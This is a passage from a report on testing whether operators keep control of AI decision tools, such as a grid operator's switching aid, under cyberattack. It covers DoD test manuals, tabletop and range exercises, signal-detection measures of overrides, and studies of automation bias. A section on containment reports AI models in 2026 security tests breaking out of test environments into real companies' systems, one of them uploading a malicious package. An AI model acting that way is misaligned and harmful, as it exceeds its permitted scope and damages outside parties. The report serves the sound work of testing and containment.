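For recovery, the manual tells test organisations to support monitoring of the system in service, including automatic alerts and the ability to disengage the system or revert to an earlier version or a safer mode. The exercise should test reverting with a separate attack, because if an intruder began altering the training data a year ago, the previous version of the model may have learned from the same false records. A company that has never checked its older versions cannot assume that any of them can be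 trusted.

Most of these tests require the developer's help. The manual tells test organisations to work with programme managers on contracts that give the testers access to the training data, trained models and training methods. A hospital or power company that buys a finished product may have no right to this access. It can still test how the product responds to altered inputs and how its own staff behave, but it will have to negotiate the access needed for the other tests before it signs the contract.

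The manual focuses on *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from examples that come with the correct answers. It excludes advanced types such as generative AI and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and reward, but says it will be updated when test procedures for them mature. It would therefore cover a tool that predicts overloaded lines from past records but not a language model that summarises security alerts. Although it excludes generative AI, the manual tells planners to account for "hallucinations", which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

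Because of the exclusion, this manual gives US defence testers no AI-specific operational procedures for tools that read attackers' text in normal use, so testers have to work these out themselves. The tools still have to be tested, and the two-stage method still applies because it covers only what an attacker can do and what happens to the mission.

### What changed in 2026

Manual 5000.103, which took effect on 25 February 2026, requires programmes to carry out developmental cyber testing before every decision to authorise a system and to repeat it as the system and the threats change. In July 2025, CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, reported that the manual was awaiting signature and that a guidebook on the same subject was already out.

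It covers only developmental testing, which it says does not replace operational testing. It therefore replaces neither Manual 5000.101 nor the two-stage method. No successor to Manual 5000.101 is known. DOT&E issued its guidebook as an interim document, so a final version may follow. Before citing a rule, test planners should check the manuals' dates and latest changes in *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list.

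A developmental test report that mentions adversarial tactics may describe a collaborative technical test, with no surprise and no realistic workload. Manual 5000.103 directs developmental testers to use attackers' tactics collaboratively, to make the most of limited test time. It also describes *purple team* testing, which combines cooperative and adversarial activities in one planned test. Operators may take part in developmental tests where practicable.

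The 2026 manual applies to all of the department's systems, including the generative AI tools that Manual 5000.101 excludes. But its guidance on AI is brief and less detailed than that in Manual 5000.101. It lists poisoned training data or model parameters, altered analytics "and other attacks", and model extraction as threats for planners to consider. It does not mention evasion or indirect prompt injection.

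### Cheaper formats

A full adversarial assessment takes operators away from their normal shifts and needs either a faithful copy of the system or permission to attack the real one, so many organisations will begin with a smaller exercise.

| Format | What participants face | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | A scenario that a facilitator describes | Gaps in plans, contacts and authority | Whether anyone would notice the attack or act in time |
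| Range exercise | Real attacks on a replica network | Whether attacks work and defenders can keep services running | Whether the organisation's own operators can control their own tool |
| Adversarial assessment | Attacks on the tool, or a faithful copy, during realistic work | Mission effects and operational control | Attacks that nobody tried and steps that white cards replaced |

#### Discussion exercises

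In a discussion exercise, or tabletop, a facilitator describes an unfolding incident and the participants say what they would do. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two tabletops on AI security incidents in 2024. According to CISA, the first lasted four hours and brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft building in Virginia. They worked through a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system.

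CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims of both exercises, which include examining how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and what information they could share. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft of CISA's playbook for working together on AI security incidents.

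A discussion can test a document of this kind well. If the draft tells a power company to inform the tool's supplier, and nobody in the room knows whom to call, the fault is obvious within minutes. A grid company could also use a discussion to ask who may take the decision tool out of service at night. It could not learn whether the night shift would realise that this was necessary, because the facilitator has to describe the incident before anyone can discuss it.

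The US Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, held on 27 April 2026, was about defending with AI rather than about attacks on an AI tool. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes a half-day event at the Pentagon for military leaders and 14 senior executives from companies that included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the scenario, an enemy in a future Indo-Pacific crisis used AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. The participants discussed which existing AI tools could help the defenders.

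The exercise raised a question about operators' control, which was whether AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions by themselves, should get more autonomy in wartime than in peacetime. Breaking Defense reported that the Army was considering a "risk continuum" policy that might allow this. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands Army Cyber Command, came away with 19 items to reflect on and improve, none of them a specific product.

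A half-day discussion can show that the Army needs a policy, but it provides almost no evidence on how much autonomy would be safe, particularly when many participants work for companies that supply AI. That evidence would have to come from trials. The Army said it intended to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days, and Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reported plans to begin fielding and testing "two potential units" of agentic tools.

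#### Range exercises

A cyber range is a replica of a network, kept apart from real systems, on which attackers and defenders use working tools. Locked Shields, run annually by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia, is the largest exercise of this kind. CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports that more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations took part in 2026. The first edition had teams from four nations, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026).

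In the Locked Shields 2026 exercise, teams had to maintain essential services during simulated real-time attacks on critical infrastructure and military systems. A CCDCOE representative quoted in *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) said that participants generally come from the military, government and private sector. Ukraine formed a joint team with Romania and Moldova.

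Locked Shields is closer to a test of operational control than a discussion is, because the teams have to keep services running. Defenders must restore a server while the attack continues, rather than describe how they would do it. But the main participants are cyber defenders, and the services belong to the range. From a good result, a power company could learn that its network specialists can work under pressure, but little about whether its control room staff would catch a dangerous recommendation from their own tool.

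The CCDCOE's other exercise, Crossed Swords, trains the attacking side as well. Dall and Hladky (2025), in *Exercise Crossed Swords*, say it aims to improve the skills of commanders who manage offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, and of the specialists who work for them. Dall and Hladky directed the 2025 edition, which had about 240 participants from 40 nations and included experiments with AI. The 2026 edition ran in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, according to Teige (2026), in *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*.

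The organisers of the 2026 exercise brought AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak into training for offensive cyber operations, Kovacs (2026) reported in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*. NATO operators built and deployed agents themselves with help from OpenAI, Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*.

AI agents can do some of the red team's work. A company that can afford human attackers for one week might use agents to repeat an attack against several shifts of operators and find out whether the first shift's result was typical. But agents that misunderstand the limits of the exercise can act on that mistake very quickly, which makes this a greater risk than with a human red team.

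### Keeping an attack inside the exercise

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI models broke into real systems unrelated to the tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. The company's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes them to a misconfiguration that left the test environment connected to the internet, although the testers had told the models they were in a simulation. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

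Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the company wants. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta confirmed that one of its models had also entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), in The Indian Express, reported the same of a Google model.

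These tests measured how well AI models can attack. They were not exercises with operators and a decision tool, but they matter to anyone planning one because the same agents can serve as a red team. They also matter because the first failure was an ordinary mistake: people had set up the test environment wrongly, and nothing else stopped the attack.

The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.103 requires no formal authorisation or certified red team for developmental tests on a closed range. This is reasonable when an attack cannot leave the range, but a single wrong network setting can let one out. The manual tells testers to use ranges instead of live systems when they expect unacceptable harm, and to check beforehand that their tools will not damage the system under test. Planners also need to check the range's boundary before the exercise, for example by trying, from every part of the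 range where an attacker might operate, to reach an outside machine that the testers own.

A list of forbidden targets is a weak barrier for an AI agent because it works only when the agent consults it, recognises the target and decides to obey. An agent told that everything is simulated, when that might be untrue, is more likely to treat a stranger's server as part of the exercise. It is safer to tell the agent exactly which systems belong to the exercise and to have it stop when it meets any other. The network should also block all other destinations, so that containment does not depend on the agent's judgement.

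The white cell also needs to watch traffic leaving the range and be able to cut the connection without asking the red team. It has to act quickly because stopping an attack does not undo it. Once a malicious package is in a public repository, for example, people outside the exercise may download it before anyone removes it.

Data can escape in a less visible way. For example, a red team might alter a thousand stored measurements during an exercise in the grid company's test environment, and an engineer might later copy that store into the training data. The next version of the tool would then be trained on the false records, months after the exercise ended. To prevent this, the white cell can copy the store before the exercise, log every change the red team makes, and compare the store with the copy before any engineer uses the data again.

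## How to measure whether operators keep control

During an exercise, the white cell can time each of the four abilities that make up operational control. These times do not show whether the tool was worth having, or whether operators rejected the bad recommendations and kept the good ones. To find that out, testers have to compare decisions made with and without the tool and count *overrides*, the recommendations that operators refuse.

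### The control timeline

| Time stamp | Definition | How the white cell can record it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manipulated output | The tool first shows a recommendation that the attack has changed | Run a clean copy of the tool on the true readings and compare the two | 14:00 |
| Notice | An operator first says or writes that the tool or its data may be wrong | Room recording, telephone log | 14:12 |
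| End of reliance | Operators act on an unchecked recommendation for the last time | Switching log, matched to the recommendations | 14:31 |
| Working fallback | Operators first do the task by other means, to an agreed standard | Decisions made from telephoned readings | 14:46 |
| Restored trust | Operators resume using a tool that engineers have verified | Engineers' checks, confirmed by the white cell | 19:30 |

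Operators' response time starts when the bad recommendation appears on the screen, because they cannot reject bad advice before the tool gives it. The intruder may have entered the network weeks earlier, but that delay measures the network defenders' performance.

In the example, the operators were exposed for 31 minutes. It took 12 minutes for anyone to notice a problem and another 19 for the operators to stop acting on the tool's advice. A display that compares readings from separate sources might help people notice sooner, and a clear rule about who may switch the tool off might help them stop using its advice earlier. People can also notice a tool's errors and still trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who had resisted an assistant's false claims trusted it afterwards as much as others trusted a helpful one.

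An operator who notices a problem may check the tool's output before stopping. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate scepticism, verification and reliance, and note that someone can try to verify an answer and still miss the error. In the control room, a doubtful operator might call up the raw readings, find that they match because they come through the same altered feed, and go back to trusting the tool. If the record had time stamps only for noticing and stopping, this would look like hesitation. The white cell should therefore log each check, its source and its result.

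Questionnaires after the shift are a poor substitute for a log of what operators did. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that satisfaction and confidence are inadequate measures of appropriate reliance, and that traces of behaviour, such as which sources people consulted, may be more direct evidence.

The white cell should also note when the first evidence that could expose the attack reached the control room. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats people's ability to detect the relevant cues as a precondition for successful monitoring. If the only meter reading that contradicts the tool's output is on a screen nobody has open, the problem is mostly the layout of the room. Better training will not help if there is no such reading.

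From 14:31 to 14:46 the operators had neither the tool nor a working fallback. A team that drops the tool at the first doubt will score well on exposure but may go a long time without either, so the results should report the two intervals together.

Some time stamps will be missing. Suppose operators notice the attack after 6, 9, 14, 22 and 35 minutes in five runs, and in a sixth run have not noticed it when the exercise ends after four hours. The average of the first five is 17 minutes, but this leaves out the worst result. It is better to report that operators noticed the attack in five of six runs, with a median time of 18 minutes across all six. Operators may also stop using the tool because it is slow, without suspecting an attack, so that run will have a time when they stopped relying on the tool but no time when they noticed the attack.

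### Three kinds of recovery

"Recovery time" can refer to several events. Appendix D of the DOT&E interim guidebook, on detection, response and restoration data, distinguishes between restoring the function, continuing by other means and removing the intruder. The distinction applies equally to a power company.

Suppose the control room operators have a working fallback at 14:46. Engineers restart the tool's server at 15:10, and the recommendations look normal again. At 17:05 the network defenders close the intruder's last account. At 19:30 engineers finish comparing the stored measurements and the model with clean copies, and the operators start using the tool again. Counting from 14:00, the company could truthfully report a recovery time of 46 minutes, 70 minutes, just over three hours or five and a half hours.

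If operators go back to the tool after the restart at 15:10, while the intruder can still alter its inputs, the white cell should record a false restoration and start the exposure clock again. The tool may still be unsafe at 17:05, after the intruder has gone, because altered measurements may remain in the data store. Before operators trust an AI tool again, its data and model therefore need to be checked as well as the network.

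### The human-machine measures in Manual 5000.101

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 lists eight areas of human-machine integration for testers to evaluate. The second column shows how each area applies to the control room.

| Area in the manual | What testers could measure |
|---|---|
| Tasks of the system and its users, and what might prevent them | Which switching decisions depend on the tool, and on which data |
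| Usability | Time and errors in finding a reading on the screen |
| Accuracy, unintended tasks, response time and workload | Share of correct recommendations; delay after a new reading; number of lines the tool can handle |
| How well users predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected range | Operators' guesses at the next recommendation, in familiar and unfamiliar states of the grid |
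| Confidence between user and system | Operators' stated confidence, set against how often the tool is right |
| Users' ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Times of notice and end of reliance; overrides |
| Instructions and resources for users | Whether the night shift can find and follow the fallback procedure |
| Effectiveness and suitability of the human-machine team | Correct decisions and mission effects |

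Of the manual's eight areas, recognising and reacting to unexpected behaviour is the closest to operational control. Its stated purpose is to prevent "unintended system performance and mission outcomes", so an operator who spots the fault but lets the harmful switching action go ahead has not achieved that purpose. The list includes no formula or pass mark, and none of its areas covers working without the system, so testers have to add their own measures of that fallback.

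In the manual, "workload" means how much work the system can handle, so the operators' own workload needs a separate measure. Operators' workload matters because, according to *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), the strength of human oversight as a security control depends on workload and time pressure, among other things. Higher "confidence" is not always better, because an operator who is 95% confident in a tool that is right 85% of the time trusts it too much.

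Measures of whether operators keep control are still immature. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems as "not yet comprehensive or mature". The guidebook covers machines that act physically and excludes decision aids, but decision aids raise many of the same problems.

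European testers face a related choice under the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of some AI systems. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a trade-off between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and tests with real people, which take far more resources. For example, a checklist can confirm that the control room has a button to switch the tool off, but only a test with operators can show whether anyone presses it in time.

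### No tool, sound tool, attacked tool

To judge the harm from an attack, testers need to know how operators perform without the tool and when it works properly. In a hypothetical exercise, control room staff would handle comparable sets of grid problems without the tool, with the tool working, and with the tool under attack. Experienced engineers would decide beforehand which switching actions count as correct.

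| Condition | Correct decisions | Difference from no tool |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 70% | – |
| Sound tool | 85% | +15 points |
| Attacked tool | 55% | −15 points |

The attack lowered operators' scores by 30 points compared with a sound tool. To judge whether operators should have switched the tool off, the company also has to compare their scores under attack with their scores without the tool. They scored 15 points lower under attack, so they would have done better on their own. If they had scored 75% under attack, the tool would have been damaged but still useful, and switching it off would have been a mistake.

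Operators could plausibly do worse with a tool under attack than with no tool. In experiments that did not pay participants for accuracy, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to mostly wrong AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right than people without access.

The same figures give a rough break-even point. If a share *p* of all decisions takes place under attack, the tool's average effect is 15(1 − *p*) − 15*p* points, which is positive as long as *p* is below one half. Attacks are rarely that common, so almost any useful tool is worth keeping if all decisions are equally important. Testers should report the results for critical missions separately, because attackers will aim for the decisions that matter more. One wrong switching action that blacks out the district with two hospitals may outweigh months of small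 improvements.

The no-tool condition has to be the real fallback, with the staff, telephones and written procedures that would be available during an attack at night. Operators who have relied on the tool for years may manage only 60% without it, even if they managed 70% before the company bought it. The 60% figure is the right one for deciding whether to switch the tool off during an attack, while the 70% figure is more relevant to whether the company should have bought it.

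### Overrides as signal detection

A score of 55% does not show what the operators did wrong. They may have accepted bad recommendations or refused good ones, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls over-reliance and under-reliance. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well people distinguish two kinds of case and how readily they raise an alarm. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

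In a second invented exercise, the tool makes 200 recommendations, and the red team has manipulated 40 of them.

| | Manipulated | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 30 | 16 |
| Accepted | 10 | 144 |
| Total | 40 | 160 |

The *hit rate* (*H*) is the share of manipulated recommendations that operators override, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The *false alarm rate* (*F*) is the share of sound ones that they override, here 16 of 160, or 10%. The measure of discernment, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), is

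*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For 75% this is 0.674 and for 10% it is −1.282, so *d′* is about 1.96. An operator who overrides at random has a *d′* of zero, however many overrides that operator makes.

A second number, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], measures bias and here comes to 0.30. It is positive when operators are reluctant to override and negative when they are quick to do so.

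Now suppose a manager warns the control room that the tool may be compromised, without saying how, and the testers repeat the exercise with comparable problems.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated recommendations overridden | 75% | 85% |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 10% | 40% |
| *d′* (discernment) | 1.96 | 1.29 |
| *c* (reluctance to override) | 0.30 | −0.39 |
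| Recommendations handled correctly | 174 of 200 | 130 of 200 |

The operators became more suspicious but worse at telling manipulated recommendations from sound ones. A company that counted only the attacks its operators caught would report a ten-point improvement, even though the share of recommendations they handled correctly fell from 87% to 65%.

Researchers have run into this confusion with real people. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), measures such as disclaimers made participants less likely to follow wrong advice but generally did not improve their reliance overall. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) found a similar problem with a game meant to teach people to recognise misinformation. Players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing, but reanalysis of most of the studies showed that players had become more doubtful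 of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false.

Several details can distort the calculation:

- **Perfect scores.** If operators override all 40 manipulated recommendations, *z*(*H*) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of overrides and 1 to the total before dividing. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used it to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. Here it would change the first *d′* from 1.96 to 1.92.
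- **Ordinary errors.** An operator who refuses a bad recommendation that no attacker caused is right to do so, but the table counts it as a false alarm. Testers should put the tool's ordinary errors in a separate column.
- **Reversed labels.** Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, count following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. This leaves *d′* unchanged but reverses the sign of *c*, so a reader who compares two reports needs to check the definitions.
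- **Agreement by coincidence.** An operator who would have chosen the same switching action anyway has not relied on the tool. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, participants answered each question before they saw the advice and again afterwards, which shows when advice changed a decision. In an exercise, testers could do this for a sample of recommendations. Doing it for all of them would alter the job, since an operator who has already formed a view is harder to mislead.

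The invented operators also seem better than real people at telling when the AI is right. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people whose first judgement disagreed with the AI's adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a *d′* of only about 0.4, but this figure covers disagreements alone, so it is not directly comparable with the invented operators' *d′*.

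### When attacks are rare

In the exercise, one recommendation in five was manipulated. Before the warning, 30 of the operators' 46 overrides (65%) were right. In ordinary service, a far smaller share of recommendations would be manipulated. If the share is one in a thousand, 100,000 recommendations include 100 manipulated ones. Operators with the same skill would override 75 of these and 9,990 of the 99,900 sound ones, so fewer than 1% of their overrides would be right.

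The overrides can still be worthwhile even though almost every alarm is false, because accepting a manipulated recommendation can do much more harm than refusing a sound one. Suppose refusing a sound recommendation does one unit of harm and accepting a manipulated one does 500. The 75 correct overrides then prevent 37,500 units of harm, while the 9,990 needless ones cause 9,990, so the operators are right to be cautious.

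In the exercise, the manager's warning led operators to catch four more manipulated recommendations but also to make 48 more needless overrides, or 12 for each extra catch. If one recommendation in a thousand were manipulated, that figure would be about 3,000. If missing a manipulated recommendation also did 500 times as much harm as a needless override, the warning would reduce the net benefit of the operators' overrides by about 90%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes, in general terms, between the loss from relying on an AI too much or too little and the loss from failing to tell its good and bad advice apart. A warning can correct only the first kind of loss unless it tells people what to look for.

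When operators doubt a recommendation, a quick check is often better than an immediate override. Suppose a telephone call to the substation detects 95% of manipulated recommendations and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. If operators call whenever they would have overridden, and refuse the recommendation only when the call confirms their doubt, they refuse about 71 manipulated recommendations and 100 sound ones. The share of overrides that are correct rises from under 1% to about 42%, but this requires roughly 10,000 calls. The calculation assumes that the call's errors are unrelated to the operator's, which is false if the substation reads from the same altered feed.

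Attacks also tend to come in clusters. After years without an attack, an intruder who gains access to the measurements may change one recommendation in five for an afternoon. Once operators have confirmed the first manipulated recommendation, they have good reason to suspect the next, so the low base rate matters most for detecting the first one.

### Operators who expect an attack

People who know they are in a security exercise look for attacks. *Creative Persuasion*, a study of phishing emails, notes that participants raise more false alerts when they know the experiment is about phishing. It told its own participants that the study was about how people manage email. In another phishing study, *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, participants knew the aim, had unlimited time and saw as many phishing emails as legitimate ones. The study lists all three as limits on how far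 its results apply to real life.

The frequency of attacks also affects the share that operators catch. When the proportion of bags with a target falls from 50% to 2%, airport security screeners searching X-ray images raise fewer alarms, both correct and false, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people may miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most one image in ten. An exercise that manipulates one recommendation in five is therefore likely to overstate the share of attacks that the same operators would catch on a normal night. The 75% hit rate in the last calculation is probably also too high, because it assumed that skill and bias would stay the same when attacks fell to one in a thousand.

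Testing at realistic manipulation rates requires many shifts. If one recommendation in a thousand were manipulated, testers would need 40,000 recommendations to collect 40 manipulated ones, or 200 shifts at 200 recommendations per shift.

Airport security offers a partial solution. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. A power company could occasionally insert a false recommendation into an ordinary shift, while software blocks operators from carrying it out. Over a year, the company would collect many observations of operators who weren't expecting an attack that day.

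However, the inserted cases change behaviour. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed 50 known targets, with feedback, into 250 ordinary displays, the students missed fewer of the ordinary targets. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and depended on how closely the inserted targets resembled the real ones. This effect is useful for training but complicates measurement, because operators would be more alert during a programme of inserted recommendations than without it, mainly to the kinds of attack it includes.

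The alternative is to tell operators nothing about an exercise beforehand. In *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a field experiment on phishing, ministry employees learned of the experiment only afterwards. However, the experiment had no data on false positives, so it could not show whether employees had become better at telling phishing from legitimate email or merely more suspicious. In a control room, complete secrecy may be unsafe or unfair to staff. A workable compromise is to announce a period of several months in which an exercise may occur, and to tell only the trusted agents the date and method.

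### Small samples and learning between runs

Forty manipulated recommendations give only imprecise estimates. With 30 overrides out of 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86% for the true hit rate and from about 1.5 to 2.5 for *d′*. For the invented warning, the interval for the fall in *d′* from 1.96 to 1.29 just includes zero, so the fall could be due to chance. The interval for the change in bias excludes zero by a wide margin. Evaluators could therefore report that the warning made operators more suspicious and probably less able to tell manipulated recommendations from sound ones.

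Even these intervals are too narrow because they treat the 200 decisions as independent. If one operator works out what is happening and tells the room, everyone starts overriding the tool, and the remaining decisions mostly reflect that one person's discovery. Each run gives only one observation of measures such as the time to notice the attack. If operators notice the attack in five runs out of five, the true rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. After ten out of ten, it could be as low as 74%. Several short exercises with different shifts are usually more informative than one long exercise with a single shift.

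When the same operators repeat an exercise, they may respond faster because they remember the first attack rather than because of new training or a better display. Using a new attack each time helps only if the attacks are equally hard to spot.

Research on the misinformation game shows how much the order of test sets can matter. An earlier study in India found that players became better at telling true headlines from false ones, but everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and a second set afterwards. The second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants, swapped the two sets for about half of them, and found no improvement.

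Testers can rotate the attacks between runs in the same way, along with the order of the conditions. The three conditions (no tool, sound tool and attacked tool) can be run in six orders, so six shifts could each have a different one. Rotation spreads the effects of practice and tiredness across the conditions, but it doesn't remove the effect of having been deceived. A shift that has just discovered an attack may reject good advice for weeks, which would lower its score in the sound-tool condition. With enough operators, it is better to give the attacked tool to separate shifts, or to run that condition last and accept that practice may inflate its scores.

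## What studies of operators have found

### Exercises under real attack

Since 2003, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has run a Cyber Assessment Program at the direction of Congress. The programme pays for red teams to attack during large US military exercises, while a command's staff or a ship's crew carry on with their mission. It therefore comes closer to testing operational control than a laboratory study can. Its value as public evidence is limited because the results given to commands are classified, and the public reports give conclusions with few numbers about what people did.

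The latest edition, in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The programme supported more than 70 events that year, and 16 of them assessed mission effects during exercises. The rest included attempts to get into secure buildings, cooperative tests and assessments of US offensive capabilities.

The programme's clearest public finding about missions came two years earlier, when DOT&E's 2023 *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reported that "relatively simple" attacks by radio had caused critical mission disruptions. In such an attack, the intruder puts malicious data into a radio signal, and the receiving equipment takes in the data. The intruder needs no account on the network. The 2022 edition had already reported major disruptions from attacks of this kind.

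DefenseScoop quoted Pentagon spokesperson Jeff Jurgensen as saying that these attacks become more attractive as ground networks improve, "despite the added difficulty". The attacks could still be technically "simple" but hard to carry out, for instance if the attacker has to be within radio range. A power company whose substations report by radio has a similar weak point, which its network defenders may not be watching.

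DOT&E does not say publicly which missions failed, how long the disruptions lasted or whether the crews realised what was happening. The finding shows that a simple attack can affect a mission, but not how well operators coped.

#### The case for fighting through

In 2022, DOT&E called for a "fight-through objective" in every major exercise, so that units would practise completing a mission during an intrusion as well as keeping intruders out. It argued that some attackers will always get in. Red teams routinely breached the outer defences of military networks that year. In 2023, defenders stopped more of them, but those that got inside generally succeeded, harming the mission.

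Commanders have been slow to allow this kind of practice because it can ruin an expensive exercise for everyone else. In 2022, exercise organisers seldom permitted realistic effects, and DOT&E admitted that it had limited data on whether units could sustain their missions under an advanced attack. In 2025, commands still allowed only "controlled, low-impact effects".

The case for fight-through training therefore rests more on reasoning than on measured results. The best support for it is a remark in the 2023 edition that commands almost always did better in later assessments. But every assessment also gave them a list of recommended fixes, and DOT&E describes no comparison group that made the fixes without the practice, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from people and how much from repaired networks.

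The 2025 edition's one finding about crews is that Navy ships reported more cyber incidents during red team attacks than they had in the past. DOT&E credits an embedded cyber defence team, which sends the ships planned responses before each assessment. The increase is encouraging, but the crews had just received a reminder, and DOT&E gives no count of false reports. The crews may only have become quicker to raise an alarm, like the operators in the invented control room after the manager's warning. The edition also lists deficiencies in how ships report and classify incidents.

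Red teams also found it harder in 2025 to gain and keep access to networks. Defences may have improved, or the red teams may have become weaker. In 2023, DOT&E reported that the Pentagon's red teams had lost many of their experienced members and would need years to recover.

Almost none of this work concerns AI. Only one of the 17 special assessments in the 2025 edition did, and DOT&E was still working with other organisations on methods and tools for attacking AI-enabled systems. The programme provides good evidence that intrusions disrupt missions, but it has published nothing about how operators behave when an attacker has corrupted their AI tool.

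### AI as a helper in NATO exercises

Two studies tested AI as a helper in large NATO cyber exercises. Neither tested AI under attack, so they cannot show whether operators would notice a compromised tool.

The first took place at the 2022 Cyber Coalition exercise in Tallinn. Six teams each had a list of objectives and tried to stop the others from achieving theirs. They also had to monitor a simulated small power grid that supported their network. The researchers gave three randomly chosen teams a prototype software agent that helps defend a network. They measured how long each team's systems stayed up and asked the teams for their own assessments. The trial mainly identified improvements for the prototype and for later exercises.

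Six teams are too few to show much more. There are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six, so even if the agent were useless, the three teams that had it would take the top three places by luck one time in 20. That ranking is the strongest result the trial could have produced, and it would only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The teams were also attacking each other, so one team's success could be another's failure.

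The second study, Sarjakivi's *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, used the 2025 edition of Locked Shields. It compared plans written by an AI agent with the real plans of 17 blue teams, all of which had received the same scenario and orders. It compared them on two decisions that a cyber defence leader has to make: what to protect first, and how to divide people and resources. Sarjakivi concludes that AI can significantly speed up planning but that people are still needed to work with it.

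Seventeen expert plans for the same problem are an unusually good standard of comparison, but a plan that resembles them would not necessarily have kept services running. The study also does not show what a team would do with a plan that an attacker had influenced, such as one that left the most important server until last.

### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. In a summary of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias produces: errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. In the control room, an operator might carry out a dangerous switching action because the tool recommended it, or overlook an overloaded line because the tool did not flag it.

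In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from a survey in nine countries. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's.

Each participant did five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, with time limits of seven or ten seconds. They gave a first answer, received advice and could then change their answer. Some rounds had no advice. The researchers varied the adviser (an AI or a human analyst), its description (extensively tested or still in testing) and whether the advice was right. The main analysis used the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice for themselves.

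| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer, extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |

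The first row understates the problem because its totals seem to include rounds in which the AI's advice was right and nobody could make this error. The totals are close to the number of easier rounds in which the AI gave any advice. The second row is a better guide to how often people follow wrong advice. It comes from a statistical model that covers only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The last four rows cover right and wrong advice together. The paper's summary statistics show overall switching at about twice these levels, so the differences between conditions are safer to use than the levels themselves.

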